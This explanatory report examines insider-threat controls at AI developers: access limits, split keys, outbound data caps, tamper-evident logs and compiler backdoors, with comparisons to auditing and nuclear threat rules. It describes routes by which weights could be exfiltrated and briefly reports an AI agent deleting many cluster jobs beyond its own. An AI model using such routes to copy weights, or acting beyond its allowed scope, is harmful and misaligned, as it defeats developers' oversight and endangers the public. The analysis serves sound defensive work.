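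OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. The move may help detection more than the turnstiles if it reduces how much each employee can read, because the insider-risk team would then have fewer people to watch for each secret.

### The cost to honest employees

Nearly everyone whom a company vets and monitors is innocent, so most of the burden falls on innocent people. Investigators read their messages, ask about their debts and sometimes suspect them wrongly. The National Research Council warned that agencies could lose skilled people through polygraph screening, because some would fail wrongly and others would leave for fear of failing. Secretly testing staff raises similar problems. Companies often send employees fake phishing emails, but Kelly says it would be highly unusual to pick an employee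 at random and tempt them to sell secrets. Investigators would normally need reasonable suspicion first.

Security also slows work down. Kelly's government job allowed no phone in the office and no work from home, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. AI companies compete on speed, and Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that their leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

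Foreign staff bear more of this burden than others. Clearance investigators ask about foreign friends and past addresses, and Kelly remarked that it is convenient when a new recruit has never left the country. The NSABB wanted federal checks on pathogen researchers to stay quick so that they would not hinder recruiting foreigners. False alarms may also be more common for some groups. The National Research Council cited evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups can show the same bodily reactions in a polygraph test as people who are lying.

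After Alfozan's arrest, some commentary extended the suspicion to foreign employees in general, including Sexton's *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (2026), published on the conservative website HotAir. Nationality is a very weak test. If 2,000 of the hypothetical company's 5,000 employees were foreign and both thieves were among them, investigating every foreign employee would mean investigating 1,998 innocent people. It would also miss American-born insiders such as Hanssen and Ames.

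OpenAI has told its critics that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and has to defend itself against insiders, criminals and states. It calls protecting its technology, data and people a matter of national importance. This justifies having the controls, but does not address how an employee can challenge a false alarm. That matters most for staff with foreign ties, because ordinary parts of their lives, such as calls to relatives abroad, are more likely to trigger one.

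## Which controls still help when the insider is capable?

Some controls limit what anyone in a particular job can do. Unlike vetting and monitoring, they don't depend on working out who means harm. An engineer who can't open a file can't copy it, whatever her motives. Most of these controls are technical, and each relies on an assumption that a capable insider will test.

### Fewer people, smaller compartments

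The simplest measure is to reduce the number of people who can reach whatever is worth stealing. In Nevo's illustration, cutting access to the model weights from fifty people to ten lowers the chance of at least one leak from 64% to 18%. The count has to include everyone who can read the file, which often means people nobody thought to list, such as storage administrators or a cloud provider's staff.

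Most people who use a model don't need to read its weights. RAND (2024) recommends interfaces that let staff run a model without being able to copy the weights. A researcher can ask the model thousands of questions this way and get only the answers. The restriction inconveniences researchers who study the weights directly. It also causes delays, because if only three people can repair the storage system, an overnight fault may have to wait until one of them is available.

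Compartments apply the same idea to information. Staff on one project cannot see what other projects hold, so an insider can steal only part of what the company knows. This limits the damage from a theft more than it prevents one. The protection depends on the parts being worth much less separately than together, and on few people being able to see several of them, though executives and system administrators usually can.

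### Approval that an administrator cannot skip

A rule requiring two signatures is useless if an administrator can copy the weights without asking anyone. The company can enforce the rule by encrypting the weights and dividing the key among several people, so that none of them can decrypt the weights alone.

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three directors should be able to recover it. The company picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each director one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two directors can work out the line from their points and find the key, but a director acting alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, so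 that one point gives no hint of the key.

An administrator who controls the storage then has only an unreadable file. But two corrupt or deceived directors can still unlock it. The company must also decrypt the weights somewhere to use them, and an insider who controls that computer can copy them there. The company also risks losing the key, because nobody can recover it if two of the three directors lose their points.

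Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a version of enforced approval. An employee who wants access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's permission at the time of the request. Access expires automatically. This is a strong barrier to a thief who has taken over one employee's account, but it is weaker against a real employee with a plausible reason, because the protection then depends on the second person's judgement.

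Several other controls listed in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report have the same limitation. Requiring approved laptops, hourly logins and network location checks makes it harder for an outsider to pose as an employee, but a real employee meets these requirements during normal work.

### The 100-day copy

A limit on outgoing data applies even to someone with every permission. Suppose a model's weights take up 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. An insider could copy them in under 15 minutes over a fast office connection of 10 gigabits a second. If the computers that hold them can send out only 10 gigabytes a day, it would take 100 days.

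The limit gives the company 100 days to notice the theft, but doesn't prevent it. The table is based on an assumed 3% chance that the company notices on each day of copying, independent of the other days.

| Size of the copy | Daily limit | Days needed | Chance that the company notices in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 1 | 3% |
| 1,000 GB | 100 GB | 10 | 26% |
| 1,000 GB | 10 GB | 100 | 95% |
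| 250 GB (compressed) | 10 GB | 25 | 53% |

The last row matters because a thief can often shrink a model's file by storing each number less precisely, though this reduces the model's quality somewhat. A developer that bases its limit on the original file size will therefore overestimate how much time it has.

A thief who copies only 1 gigabyte a day might pass the traffic off as ordinary work, but would need almost three years to copy the whole model, which would be badly out of date by then. The thief also gains little from stopping early, since a model with half its numbers missing won't normally run.

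The 95% figure depends on somebody watching the channel the thief uses. If nobody does, the chance of noticing is zero on each of the 100 days. The limit also has to cover every way data can leave the server. A 1-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so an insider who can plug one into the server, or remove a disk from it, doesn't need the network.

An insider may also try to hide pieces of the weights in replies to customers. A service that sends 100 million 1,000-character replies a day sends out about 100 gigabytes of text. A 10-gigabyte limit would shut it down, so the company has to treat customer traffic separately. The company will also need an exception to the limit so that it can move weights to a new data centre without waiting 100 days, and a determined insider will want to find out who can grant one.

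Anthropic has disclosed that it uses this kind of control, but not how many gigabytes a day it allows. In May 2025 it called its limits "preliminary" and experimental. It expected them eventually to be low enough to make stealing the weights before detection very difficult, even for thieves who had otherwise broken deep into its systems. It also listed reducing exceptions to its controls as unfinished work. Its August 2026 risk report still included outbound limits among its ten controls, but according to rud.is, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which. Outsiders therefore can't work out how long it would take to copy a Claude model.

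Keeping the figure secret makes sense because a thief could use it to plan, though the employees who run the network presumably know it. Anthropic reported that setting the limits also forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems, a benefit that doesn't depend on the figure.

### Records and recovery

A theft that takes 100 days leaves records throughout that time, unless the thief can delete them. Administrators often can, because the people who run a system usually also manage its logs. One remedy is to send each log entry immediately to a computer that the administrators do not control.

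Another way to protect a log is to chain its entries together. Each new entry includes a short code, called a hash, that the software computes from the entry before it. If an administrator changes Tuesday's entry, the hashes in all the later entries no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, but an outside auditor who had already received a copy of Friday's hash would notice the difference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recommend storage that physically can be written only once, for critical records at companies that face capable states.

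These methods protect an entry after the system has made it, but they can't show that the entry was true or that the system recorded everything. rud.is describes an incident at Anthropic in which an AI agent deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but could not confirm this because it had not been logging the AI use of the employee involved.

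Anthropic wants to close such gaps. Its public roadmap sets a goal of keeping central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027 and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models. Such an archive would somewhat reduce employees' privacy. It would also put a lot of information useful to a spy in one place, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools with broad access can reveal restricted material to unauthorised staff.

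Recovery plans are for when the other controls have failed, and they work best against sabotage. A company that keeps clean copies of its weights, training data and software can replace whatever an insider has altered, as long as the insider could not reach the copies too. The code-hosting company Code Spaces closed in June 2014 after an intruder got into its cloud control panel and deleted its data along with most of its backups, which the same panel controlled.

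Some of the copies also have to predate the tampering. In research that CISA cited, insider incidents took an average of 81 days to contain. If a company keeps daily backups for 30 days and discovers the tampering after 81, every backup contains the altered version. Keeping one copy a month for several years takes more storage but solves that problem.

A person can also be a single point of failure. In July 2008 Terry Childs, a network administrator for the city of San Francisco, refused to give his superiors the passwords to the network he ran. The network kept working, but nobody else could manage it for more than a week, until Childs, by then in jail, gave the passwords to the mayor. If other officials had held a sealed set of emergency passwords and tested them regularly, his refusal would have mattered much less.

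Recovery helps far less against theft, because nobody can take back a stolen copy. At most, a company can ensure in advance that one theft doesn't yield everything.

### What the NSA did after Snowden

The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to introduce many of these controls at once after an insider, Edward Snowden, showed how badly it needed them. Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, had unusually wide access because he was a system administrator. In June 2013, soon after his disclosures began, the agency's director, General Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule for system administrators. In August he said the NSA planned to cut their number by about 90% and automate much of their work.

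The NSA started 40 reforms under the name "Secure the Net" and told Congress in June 2015 that it had completed 34 of them. Congress asked for an independent check, and the Department of Defense Inspector General reported the results in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The report was secret until June 2017, when the government released a redacted version in response to a freedom-of-information request (Government Executive, 2017).

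The auditors chose seven reforms that mattered most for controlling people with privileged access, meaning more access than ordinary work requires. They visited four sites.

| Reform | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Divide administrators' access into tiers | Done |
| Count the administrators and remove access they don't need | Done |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done, with unlocked server racks at three of the four sites |
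| Two-stage login for administrators | Partly done, with some high-risk users left out |
| Software to monitor privileged users | Not fully in place |
| Fewer privileged users | Not achieved, and numbers rose after a recount |
| Fewer people allowed to move data on removable media | Not achieved, and numbers rose over the following year |

The unlocked racks undermined the two-person rule. Two people had to enter the room together, but once inside, either could reach the equipment while the other looked away.

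The failure to reduce numbers is more revealing, because the NSA did not know how many privileged users it had at the start. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, it had tracked them on a spreadsheet kept by hand, which it no longer had. Its list of people allowed to use removable media had become corrupted in the months before the breach. The agency made everyone on that list apply again, compared the number of applications with an earlier estimate that it could not support, and reported the difference as a reduction.

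The NSA told the auditors that it had needed to act quickly and called its progress "a good news story". It also argued that no plan could eliminate the risk from insiders. The auditors agreed on that point but thought the agency could have reduced the risk further. They blamed its lack of a strategy that included a way to measure whether each reform was complete.

According to the audit, the agency had not finished basic reforms after three years, despite its enormous resources and strong motive. The audit doesn't show whether completing those reforms would have stopped Snowden, who took about 1.5 million documents over nine months by the auditors' count. The auditors did not choose the four sites at random, and their findings describe the agency in 2016.

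The FBI arrested Harold Martin, another contractor who had worked at the NSA, two days before the report was signed. He had been taking secret material home for about two decades, both before and after Snowden's leaks, and was later sentenced to nine years in prison.

### Who builds the controls?

Technical controls move trust from the people who use a system to the people who design, build and maintain it. An engineer who can't copy a model's weights without a second approval may be able to edit the software that enforces this rule. Companies therefore review changes to that software. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to its security code and uses Claude to help review routine ones. The people who maintain the review tool need their changes reviewed too.

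Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how to hide a back door in a compiler, the program that translates programmers' source code into instructions for the machine. No inspection of source code would find the back door, and hardly anyone reads the machine instructions.

Thompson first altered the compiler to recognise the program that checks passwords at login. Whenever the compiler translated that program, it added an instruction to also accept a password he had chosen. The login program's source code was unchanged, but anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen the alteration.

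So Thompson added a second alteration, which made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete them from the source code. Every compiler built with the corrupt one would also be corrupt, though its source code showed no sign of it. He concluded that reading source code cannot protect people from code they didn't write entirely themselves, and added that the same attack could work at lower levels, including the hardware.

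David Wheeler, an American computer scientist, developed a partial answer called diverse double-compiling, which he published in 2005 and expanded in a 2009 dissertation. It needs a second compiler, preferably one that different people wrote. Suppose a company suspects compiler A and has its source code:

1. The company translates A's source code with the second compiler, B. The result is a new version of A. It contains different machine instructions from the original, because B translates differently, but it should do the same job.
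2. It uses this new version to translate A's source code again.
3. It compares the result with the original A, bit by bit.

If A has not been tampered with, the two files should be identical, because the same source code has passed through two compilers that do the same job. If A contains Thompson's back door, the files will differ, because B does not insert it. Wheeler demonstrated the method on several compilers, including the widely used GCC and one he knew to be corrupt.

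The check requires compilers that always produce the same output from the same input, which takes work to arrange. It also assumes that B doesn't contain the same back door, although B can have other faults, so the company doesn't have to trust it completely. An attacker who corrupted both compilers in a coordinated way would pass the check, because the protection comes from the compilers' independence, as it does with two human reviewers. A match also proves only that the program corresponds to its source code, so someone still has to read the source code and recognise any back door written into it.

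AI developers similarly need to know whether the model that is running is the one they approved. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. This could expose an insider who secretly swapped the model, but not one who had corrupted the training data, because the company would be checking the answers against weights that were already compromised.

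### Ideas in people's heads

Outbound limits and divided keys suit large files such as model weights, but they are less suited to protecting a research method, which may fit on one page. Under a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, 3 kilobytes of text would take about a fortieth of a second to send, and an employee who remembers the method doesn't have to send anything.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartments the centre of their plan for protecting research methods. They define five levels of protection, from one that stops amateurs to one that might withstand the most capable states. They use an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data, to show how the levels differ. She needs to know how a secret training recipe responds to different data, but she doesn't need the recipe itself.

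In a company with no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel with dozens of readers, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. At level 2, the head of the other team gives her a summary instead, though only habit and good management stop him from sending everything. At level 3, software blocks her from the other team's files. A researcher with access writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and a monitoring system flags the transfer because the two teams have never exchanged anything.

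At level 4, two people must approve the summary, and Chen's copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her if the copy leaked. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so even an intruder who controlled all her team's servers would learn nothing about the recipe. At level 5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. She sends her question through an administrator, and two people carry the answer between separate buildings on removable media.

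Even level 5 does not stop a recipe's inventors from remembering it. It does ensure that each of them can betray only one recipe, so a spy service that wants every recipe has to recruit someone in every compartment. The inventors may also leave for a competitor, and California, where many AI companies are based, refuses to enforce most contracts that forbid this.

Compartments can help by delaying a leak, because some methods give the company an advantage for only a few weeks before others discover them or something better replaces them. After a six-month delay, the thief may get something that everyone already knows.

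### Is the protection worth the cost?

The first two levels impose little burden, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers may already meet them. Level 3 starts to slow work down. At level 4, staff must report certain relationships, follow strict travel rules and have their publications reviewed. Level 5 bans remote work on protected methods and may require staff to live on site.

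The researchers consulted 20 experts, who disagreed sharply about whether the higher security levels were worth it. Both sides mostly accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they differed over whether protecting what the company stood to lose justified so much disruption. Opinions also varied with professional background. Some cybersecurity specialists doubted the need for soundproofed rooms and shielding against radio signals, which most of the experts from intelligence agencies thought essential.

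In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) argues that strong protection is worth its burdens, because once AI does much of the research, a company that is sabotaged at the wrong moment might never catch up. She co-leads a group that aims to give American developers the option of RAND's highest level of protection. But she also thinks that the extreme compartments typical of government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that government security clearances take too long. She doubts that many leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert.

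A related measure is to cut a company's most sensitive systems off from outside networks. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that this was feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype to test how much productivity would be lost, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had done less work on the physical security that such a network would also need.

The disagreement over strict compartments depends on how much they reduce theft and how much they slow research. As a rough illustration, suppose the theft of a method would shorten a company's lead over a rival by eight months, and strict compartments would cut the yearly chance of such a theft from 30% to 10%. They would then save 1.6 months of lead a year on average (20% of eight). If they slowed research by 10%, the company would lose 1.2 months a year and still come out ahead, but if they slowed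 it by 15%, it would lose 1.8 months and be worse off. Nobody has published good estimates of either the theft rate or the slowdown, so both sides can choose numbers that support their view.

The case for protecting weights is stronger than the case for protecting methods, because a company can lock up a few servers without changing how most of its researchers work. It makes sense to reserve the strictest compartments for the few methods whose leak would matter most and accept that some of the others will leak.

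The calculation also counts only the company's own lead. If a stolen method made it easier to build a biological weapon, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, so the company has too little reason to pay for protection. Thiergart suggests that governments could partly correct this by offering cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations to companies that reach a high level of security.

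## How do auditing and nuclear security state what they cannot guarantee?

Some risk remains whatever controls an organisation uses. Security specialists call this residual risk. Few organisations describe theirs in public, but auditors and nuclear regulators have written theirs into their rules for decades. An auditor claims high but incomplete confidence in a company's accounts, regardless of who might have falsified them. A nuclear regulator describes a particular kind of attacker and requires plants to be able to defeat it.

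### What an auditor promises

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's financial statements are free of material misstatement, meaning an error or falsehood big enough to matter to investors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. It requires them to obtain "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute. Under its standard *AS 1000*, auditors reach this by collecting evidence until the risk of a wrong opinion is "appropriately low", a level the board does not define as a percentage.

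The word "material" excludes a lot of insider crime. If the auditor of a large company treats anything under £5 million as immaterial, the promise doesn't cover a clerk who steals £40,000 a year. Even a huge theft doesn't make the accounts wrong if the company has discovered it and recorded the loss.

Companies make a similar promise about their own controls. Many use a framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of American accounting and finance associations. COSO accepts that even effective controls provide only reasonable assurance, and it calls the causes of failure inherent limitations. People misjudge situations and make simple mistakes. Managers can override controls, and staff or outsiders can collude to get round them. A company may also have chosen unsuitable objectives or be affected by events it can't control.

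A company can estimate how often its staff will make mistakes, but not how often someone will choose to override a control or collude.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets standards that auditors use in more than 130 jurisdictions. Its 2025 standard, *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements*, warns that auditors are more likely to miss fraud than error, because fraudsters hide what they do. The risk is greater when managers commit the fraud, since they can alter the records and override the controls that stop other employees. The chance of detection also depends on the fraudster's skill, the amount of collusion and the size of each false entry.

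### How a careful audit can miss a fraud

Suppose a furniture maker reports a £3 million sale that never took place. The sales director forges an invoice, and the warehouse manager signs a false delivery note. The auditor compares the two documents, finds that they match, and writes to the customer, where an accomplice confirms the debt.

The PCAOB accepts in its fraud standard, *AS 2401*, that collusion can mislead an auditor who has "properly performed the audit", for example through false confirmations from third parties. It adds that audits rarely involve authenticating documents and that auditors are not trained to do so. If a furniture maker's customer falsely confirms a sale, an auditor who took proper care and believed the confirmation is therefore wrong but not at fault, because auditors are responsible for the care they take and not for the result. An auditor who never contacted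 the customer would be at fault even if the sale were genuine.

A single level of assurance can conceal how much the risk varies. Suppose a group of companies makes 98 material errors and suffers 2 collusive frauds. The companies' own controls catch half the errors, and auditors catch 90% of the rest, so about 5 errors remain. The controls catch neither fraud, and auditors have only a 20% chance of catching each one. On average, four out of five collusive frauds go undetected, even though the overall detection rate of 93.5% sounds like high assurance.

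### Does the wording shield auditors?

Critics suspect that auditors find this language convenient. When the German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020, it admitted that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in the Philippines probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years. EY responded, in almost the same terms as the auditing standards, that even the most robust audit may not uncover a collusive fraud.

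The standards did not protect EY completely. For several years it had reportedly relied on documents from a trustee instead of asking the bank directly whether the money was there. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator found that EY had breached its duties, fined it €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies. Collusion, even if it was real, does not excuse an auditor for skipping a basic check.

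Audit firms have tried to keep some of the limiting language. When the PCAOB proposed to rewrite its general standard, the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2023), which represents American audit firms, argued that the changes would expand auditors' responsibilities and confuse investors about how much assurance an audit provides. Some firms wanted to keep a passage from a 1932 legal treatise, under which a professional answers for "good faith and integrity, but not for infallibility". The PCAOB (2024) dropped the passage but maintained that the duty of care had not changed.

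The IAASB's revised fraud standard, which applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, still states the limitations of an audit, but now in a separate passage after the auditor's responsibilities. The IAASB also clarified that these limitations do not justify accepting weak evidence.

The critics are partly right. The statement about collusion is true, and deleting it would not help auditors find more fraud. But investors can't see an auditor's working papers, so after a scandal they can't tell whether the auditor was deceived or careless unless someone independent reads them. PCAOB inspectors do this for a sample of audits, and in about 46% of those reviewed in 2023 they found that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The inspectors choose many audits that look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, investors shouldn't assume that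 an auditor who missed a fraud had followed the standard.

### The attacker a nuclear plant must stop

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines a design basis threat, which describes the people who might try to sabotage a plant or steal nuclear material. According to the NRC, the design basis threat has been part of its rules since 1979. Operators must be able to defend against this threat "with high assurance".

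The public version is in section 73.1 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.1). The eCFR's *Purpose and scope* requires plants to prepare for well-trained attackers who are "willing to kill or be killed". These attackers may carry automatic weapons and explosives and enter at several points at once. The threat also includes vehicle bombs, boat bombs and cyberattacks.

The rule covers insiders in two ways. The outside attackers may have "knowledgeable inside assistance", which can be passive, such as supplying information, or active, such as disabling alarms or joining the attack. The rule also separately lists "An internal threat", with no further detail. For theft of nuclear material, an older version explicitly included a conspiracy between individuals "in any position" who might have "detailed knowledge" of the plant. The current wording doesn't exclude a conspiracy,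 but the public can't tell from it how many insiders a plant must withstand.

The NRC keeps the number of attackers and the details of their weapons in restricted documents, but some older figures are public. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the design basis threat in the 1990s was a single team of three attackers, helped by one passive insider who could give them information but not take part. A plant that could defeat this team had not shown that it could defeat the same three attackers if the insider also switched off an alarm.

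A nuclear plant's promise to defend against a defined threat is fairly easy to test, unlike an auditor's promise. US law requires "force-on-force" exercises at each plant every three years, in which a mock attack team tries to reach and disable vital equipment. If the team succeeds, the plant has failed against the defined threat, even if the attackers were unusually clever.

### Who carries the risk beyond the line?

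Under another rule, 10 CFR 50.13, operators need not take measures for the "specific purpose" of protecting a plant against attack or sabotage by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person" (reproduced in FindLaw's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*). The rule dates from the 1960s, when people feared that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida (Congressional Research Service, 2008).

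A plant still can't ignore an employee who works for a foreign state. Guards can't tell who recruited a saboteur, and a lock that stops an angry technician also stops a foreign agent with the same access. But the operator doesn't have to add protection just because a state could provide better tools or more accomplices.

Beyond that point, defence is the job of the police, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. If they fail, people living near the plant suffer the consequences. The US Price-Anderson Act requires nuclear operators to contribute to a fund of roughly $16 billion to compensate the public after an accident, but the Act excludes claims arising from an act of war.

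In auditing, investors, lenders and employees bear the loss when a properly done audit misses a fraud. They may be able to sue the fraudsters, who have often spent the money, but they have a weak claim against the auditor. In both fields, the people who bear most of the remaining risk had little say in where the limits of protection were set.

### What each approach hides

| | Auditing | Nuclear security |
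|---|---|---|
| Threat covered | Any cause of a material misstatement | A defined attacker |
| Confidence claimed | High, but not absolute | High, within the definition |
| Main stated exception | Some misstatements will escape a proper audit | Enemies of the United States |
| Main test | Whether the auditor followed the standard | Whether the plant defeats a mock attack |

The auditor's wording suits a field in which nobody can list all the ways to falsify accounts, but it doesn't show how far confidence falls when the wrongdoers are senior, skilled or working together. American audit reports also don't usually state what amount the auditor treated as material, although British reports on listed companies do.

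Under the nuclear approach, a regulator must decide whether a plant has to withstand one insider or two, and whether they can use a weapon. An operator can then design a defence against that threat and test it. The public knows that a limit exists but not exactly what it is, because publishing the details would help an attacker, who could bring one more person than the plant had prepared for. But secrecy also makes it easy to change the limit without anyone outside noticing.

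### When cost or lobbying sets the threat

Suppose 70% of sabotage attempts at a plant would involve one insider, 20% would involve two and 10% would involve more. The regulator requires the plant to withstand two insiders, and the plant stops 95% of attempts by one or two. If it stops none by larger groups, it stops 85.5% of all attempts. The industry then persuades the regulator that planning for pairs costs too much, so the plant drops the extra protection and no longer stops them. It still stops 95% of attempts by lone insiders, so its test results look as good as before, but it now stops only 66.5% of all attempts.

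Real defences don't stop working exactly at the defined limit, so the drop would probably be smaller. But "high assurance" refers to performance against the definition, and a plant can still meet that standard while becoming less safe.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) came under pressure to strengthen the design basis threat, the attack that nuclear plants must be able to defend against. It did so in April 2003, but many critics wanted the threat to include several separate, coordinated attacks. The NRC replied that nobody could reasonably expect a plant's private guards to defend against every threat, such as an attack from the air. In 2009, a federal appeals court upheld its decision to leave aircraft attacks out of the design basis threat.

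The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, examined how the commission had reached its decisions. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) found that the NRC's threat specialists had drafted recommendations, heard from the industry and then changed some of them. GAO thought this made it appear that the NRC had based the changes on what companies considered reasonable and feasible to defend against. NRC officials answered that the changes came from further analysis of intelligence. Danielle Brian, who led the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, went further than GAO, telling Congress that the industry's influence was inappropriate and objecting that companies could lobby the security staff before the commissioners had received a recommendation.

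GAO had found an appearance of influence, but this did not prove that lobbying had lowered the threat. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it had, because the intelligence was secret and the commissioners had no written criteria for checking their reasons. GAO therefore recommended that the commissioners specify which features of an attack would make it the work of an enemy of the United States, or otherwise more than a private force could handle. GAO later recorded the recommendation as implemented, citing the revised rule of March 2007, which added cyberattacks and boat bombs.

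Regulators have to consider cost, because no company can afford to defend against every possible attacker. But deciding what attackers can do and what operators can afford in the same step can hide a gap in protection. If specialists first estimate that three insiders might conspire, and commissioners then decide that operators need to plan for only one, the government knows about the gap and can try to cover it. If the specialists write "one insider" because they expect the industry to object to three, nobody knows the gap exists.

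A regulator can also relax what operators must do without changing the threat they must defend against. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed a broad revision of its security rules, following an executive order to reduce unnecessary burdens. Reactors would still have to withstand the design basis threat, but operators would decide how many armed responders they needed instead of having to keep at least ten. Each guard would have to take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of every year. Operators would also stop rechecking employees' credit histories, because the commission considers criminal-record updates and observation of behaviour better at revealing problems.

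The proposal also replaces "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance". The commission had decided in 2016 that the two phrases were functionally equivalent and that nobody should read the security rules as requiring zero risk. The new phrase comes from nuclear safety law, not from auditing, and the NRC doesn't attach a percentage to either phrase.

The NRC estimates that the changes would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how it discounts future savings. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the whole purpose is to save reactor owners money, and that plants would become more vulnerable to attack. The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the proposal in an NRC statement, arguing that the existing rules reflected past threats and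 technologies and that the new ones would concentrate on credible threats. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when the NRC finalised a licensing rule, its first major change to reactor rules under the executive order, according to gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (2026).

Dropping a fixed number of guards can be reasonable, because ten may be too few at one plant and more than another needs, and the regulator learns more from a realistic exercise than from a headcount. But this argument depends on the exercises, which the NRC is also changing. *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the NRC will stop leading the mock attacks by 2028 and will observe while operators run them. The NRC will still review and approve the scenarios (NRC, 2026). But an approved scenario would not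 have made the test at the Y-12 weapons site reliable, because managers there tipped off the guards.

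## What do AI developers, and the rules on them, promise about insiders?

AI developers also name the attackers they mean to stop and leave others out, much as a design basis threat does for a nuclear plant, but a developer usually writes its own list. Some borrow their terms from a scale RAND published in 2024.

### RAND's five levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, which a developer reaches when it can probably stop most attacks by that class.

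| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
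| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Insiders first appear at SL3, where RAND's examples include disgruntled employees. At the two highest levels, a state can use insiders as one of its tools. An engineer with the same login can therefore belong to the third class of attacker when she acts alone and to the fifth when a major power directs her.

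The levels describe what a company can withstand. RAND recommends measures for each level, but a company that installs all of them has still not reached the level if it leaves its server racks unlocked.

Published estimates of where developers stand in 2026 are rough. According to rud.is, Anthropic stated in its August 2026 risk report that no frontier AI developer, itself included, could protect its weights against sophisticated insiders or against states using new chains of unknown software flaws. If Anthropic is right, the whole industry is below SL4. However, Anthropic cannot inspect its competitors' defences, and it has some interest in believing that nobody does better. The estimate by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used a separate scale, for protecting research methods.

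Anthropic's "ASL-3" security standard is easy to confuse with SL3, RAND's third security level, which covers insiders. ASL-3 now excludes insiders who can access the weights.

### The footnote that changed in May 2025

The ASL-3 standard comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks first published in September 2023. The standard was meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To meet it, Anthropic had to show that it was "highly protected" against most attackers' attempts to steal such a model's weights.

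Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), in force from 31 March 2025, listed organised criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees among the attackers the standard covered. A footnote on employees promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The main text also excluded state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, for example by compromising an insider.

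Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect six weeks later, on 14 May. The list of attackers, which included employees, stayed the same, but Anthropic rewrote the footnote. Anthropic now promised controls only against "basic insider risk", and excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state.

The new footnote defines "sophisticated" by access rather than skill. A basic insider has no access, permanent or temporary, to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access. The table applies both footnotes to four invented employees.

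| Employee | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| An accountant without access to the weights, who has planned a theft for two years | Covered | Covered |
| A careless engineer with permanent access, who wants to sell a copy | Covered | Excluded |
| An engineer who can request access for an hour, acting out of resentment | Covered | Excluded |
| A receptionist whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited | Unclear | Excluded |

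This definition classes the careless engineer as "sophisticated" and the patient accountant as "basic". An engineer who could request access but hasn't done so fits both definitions.

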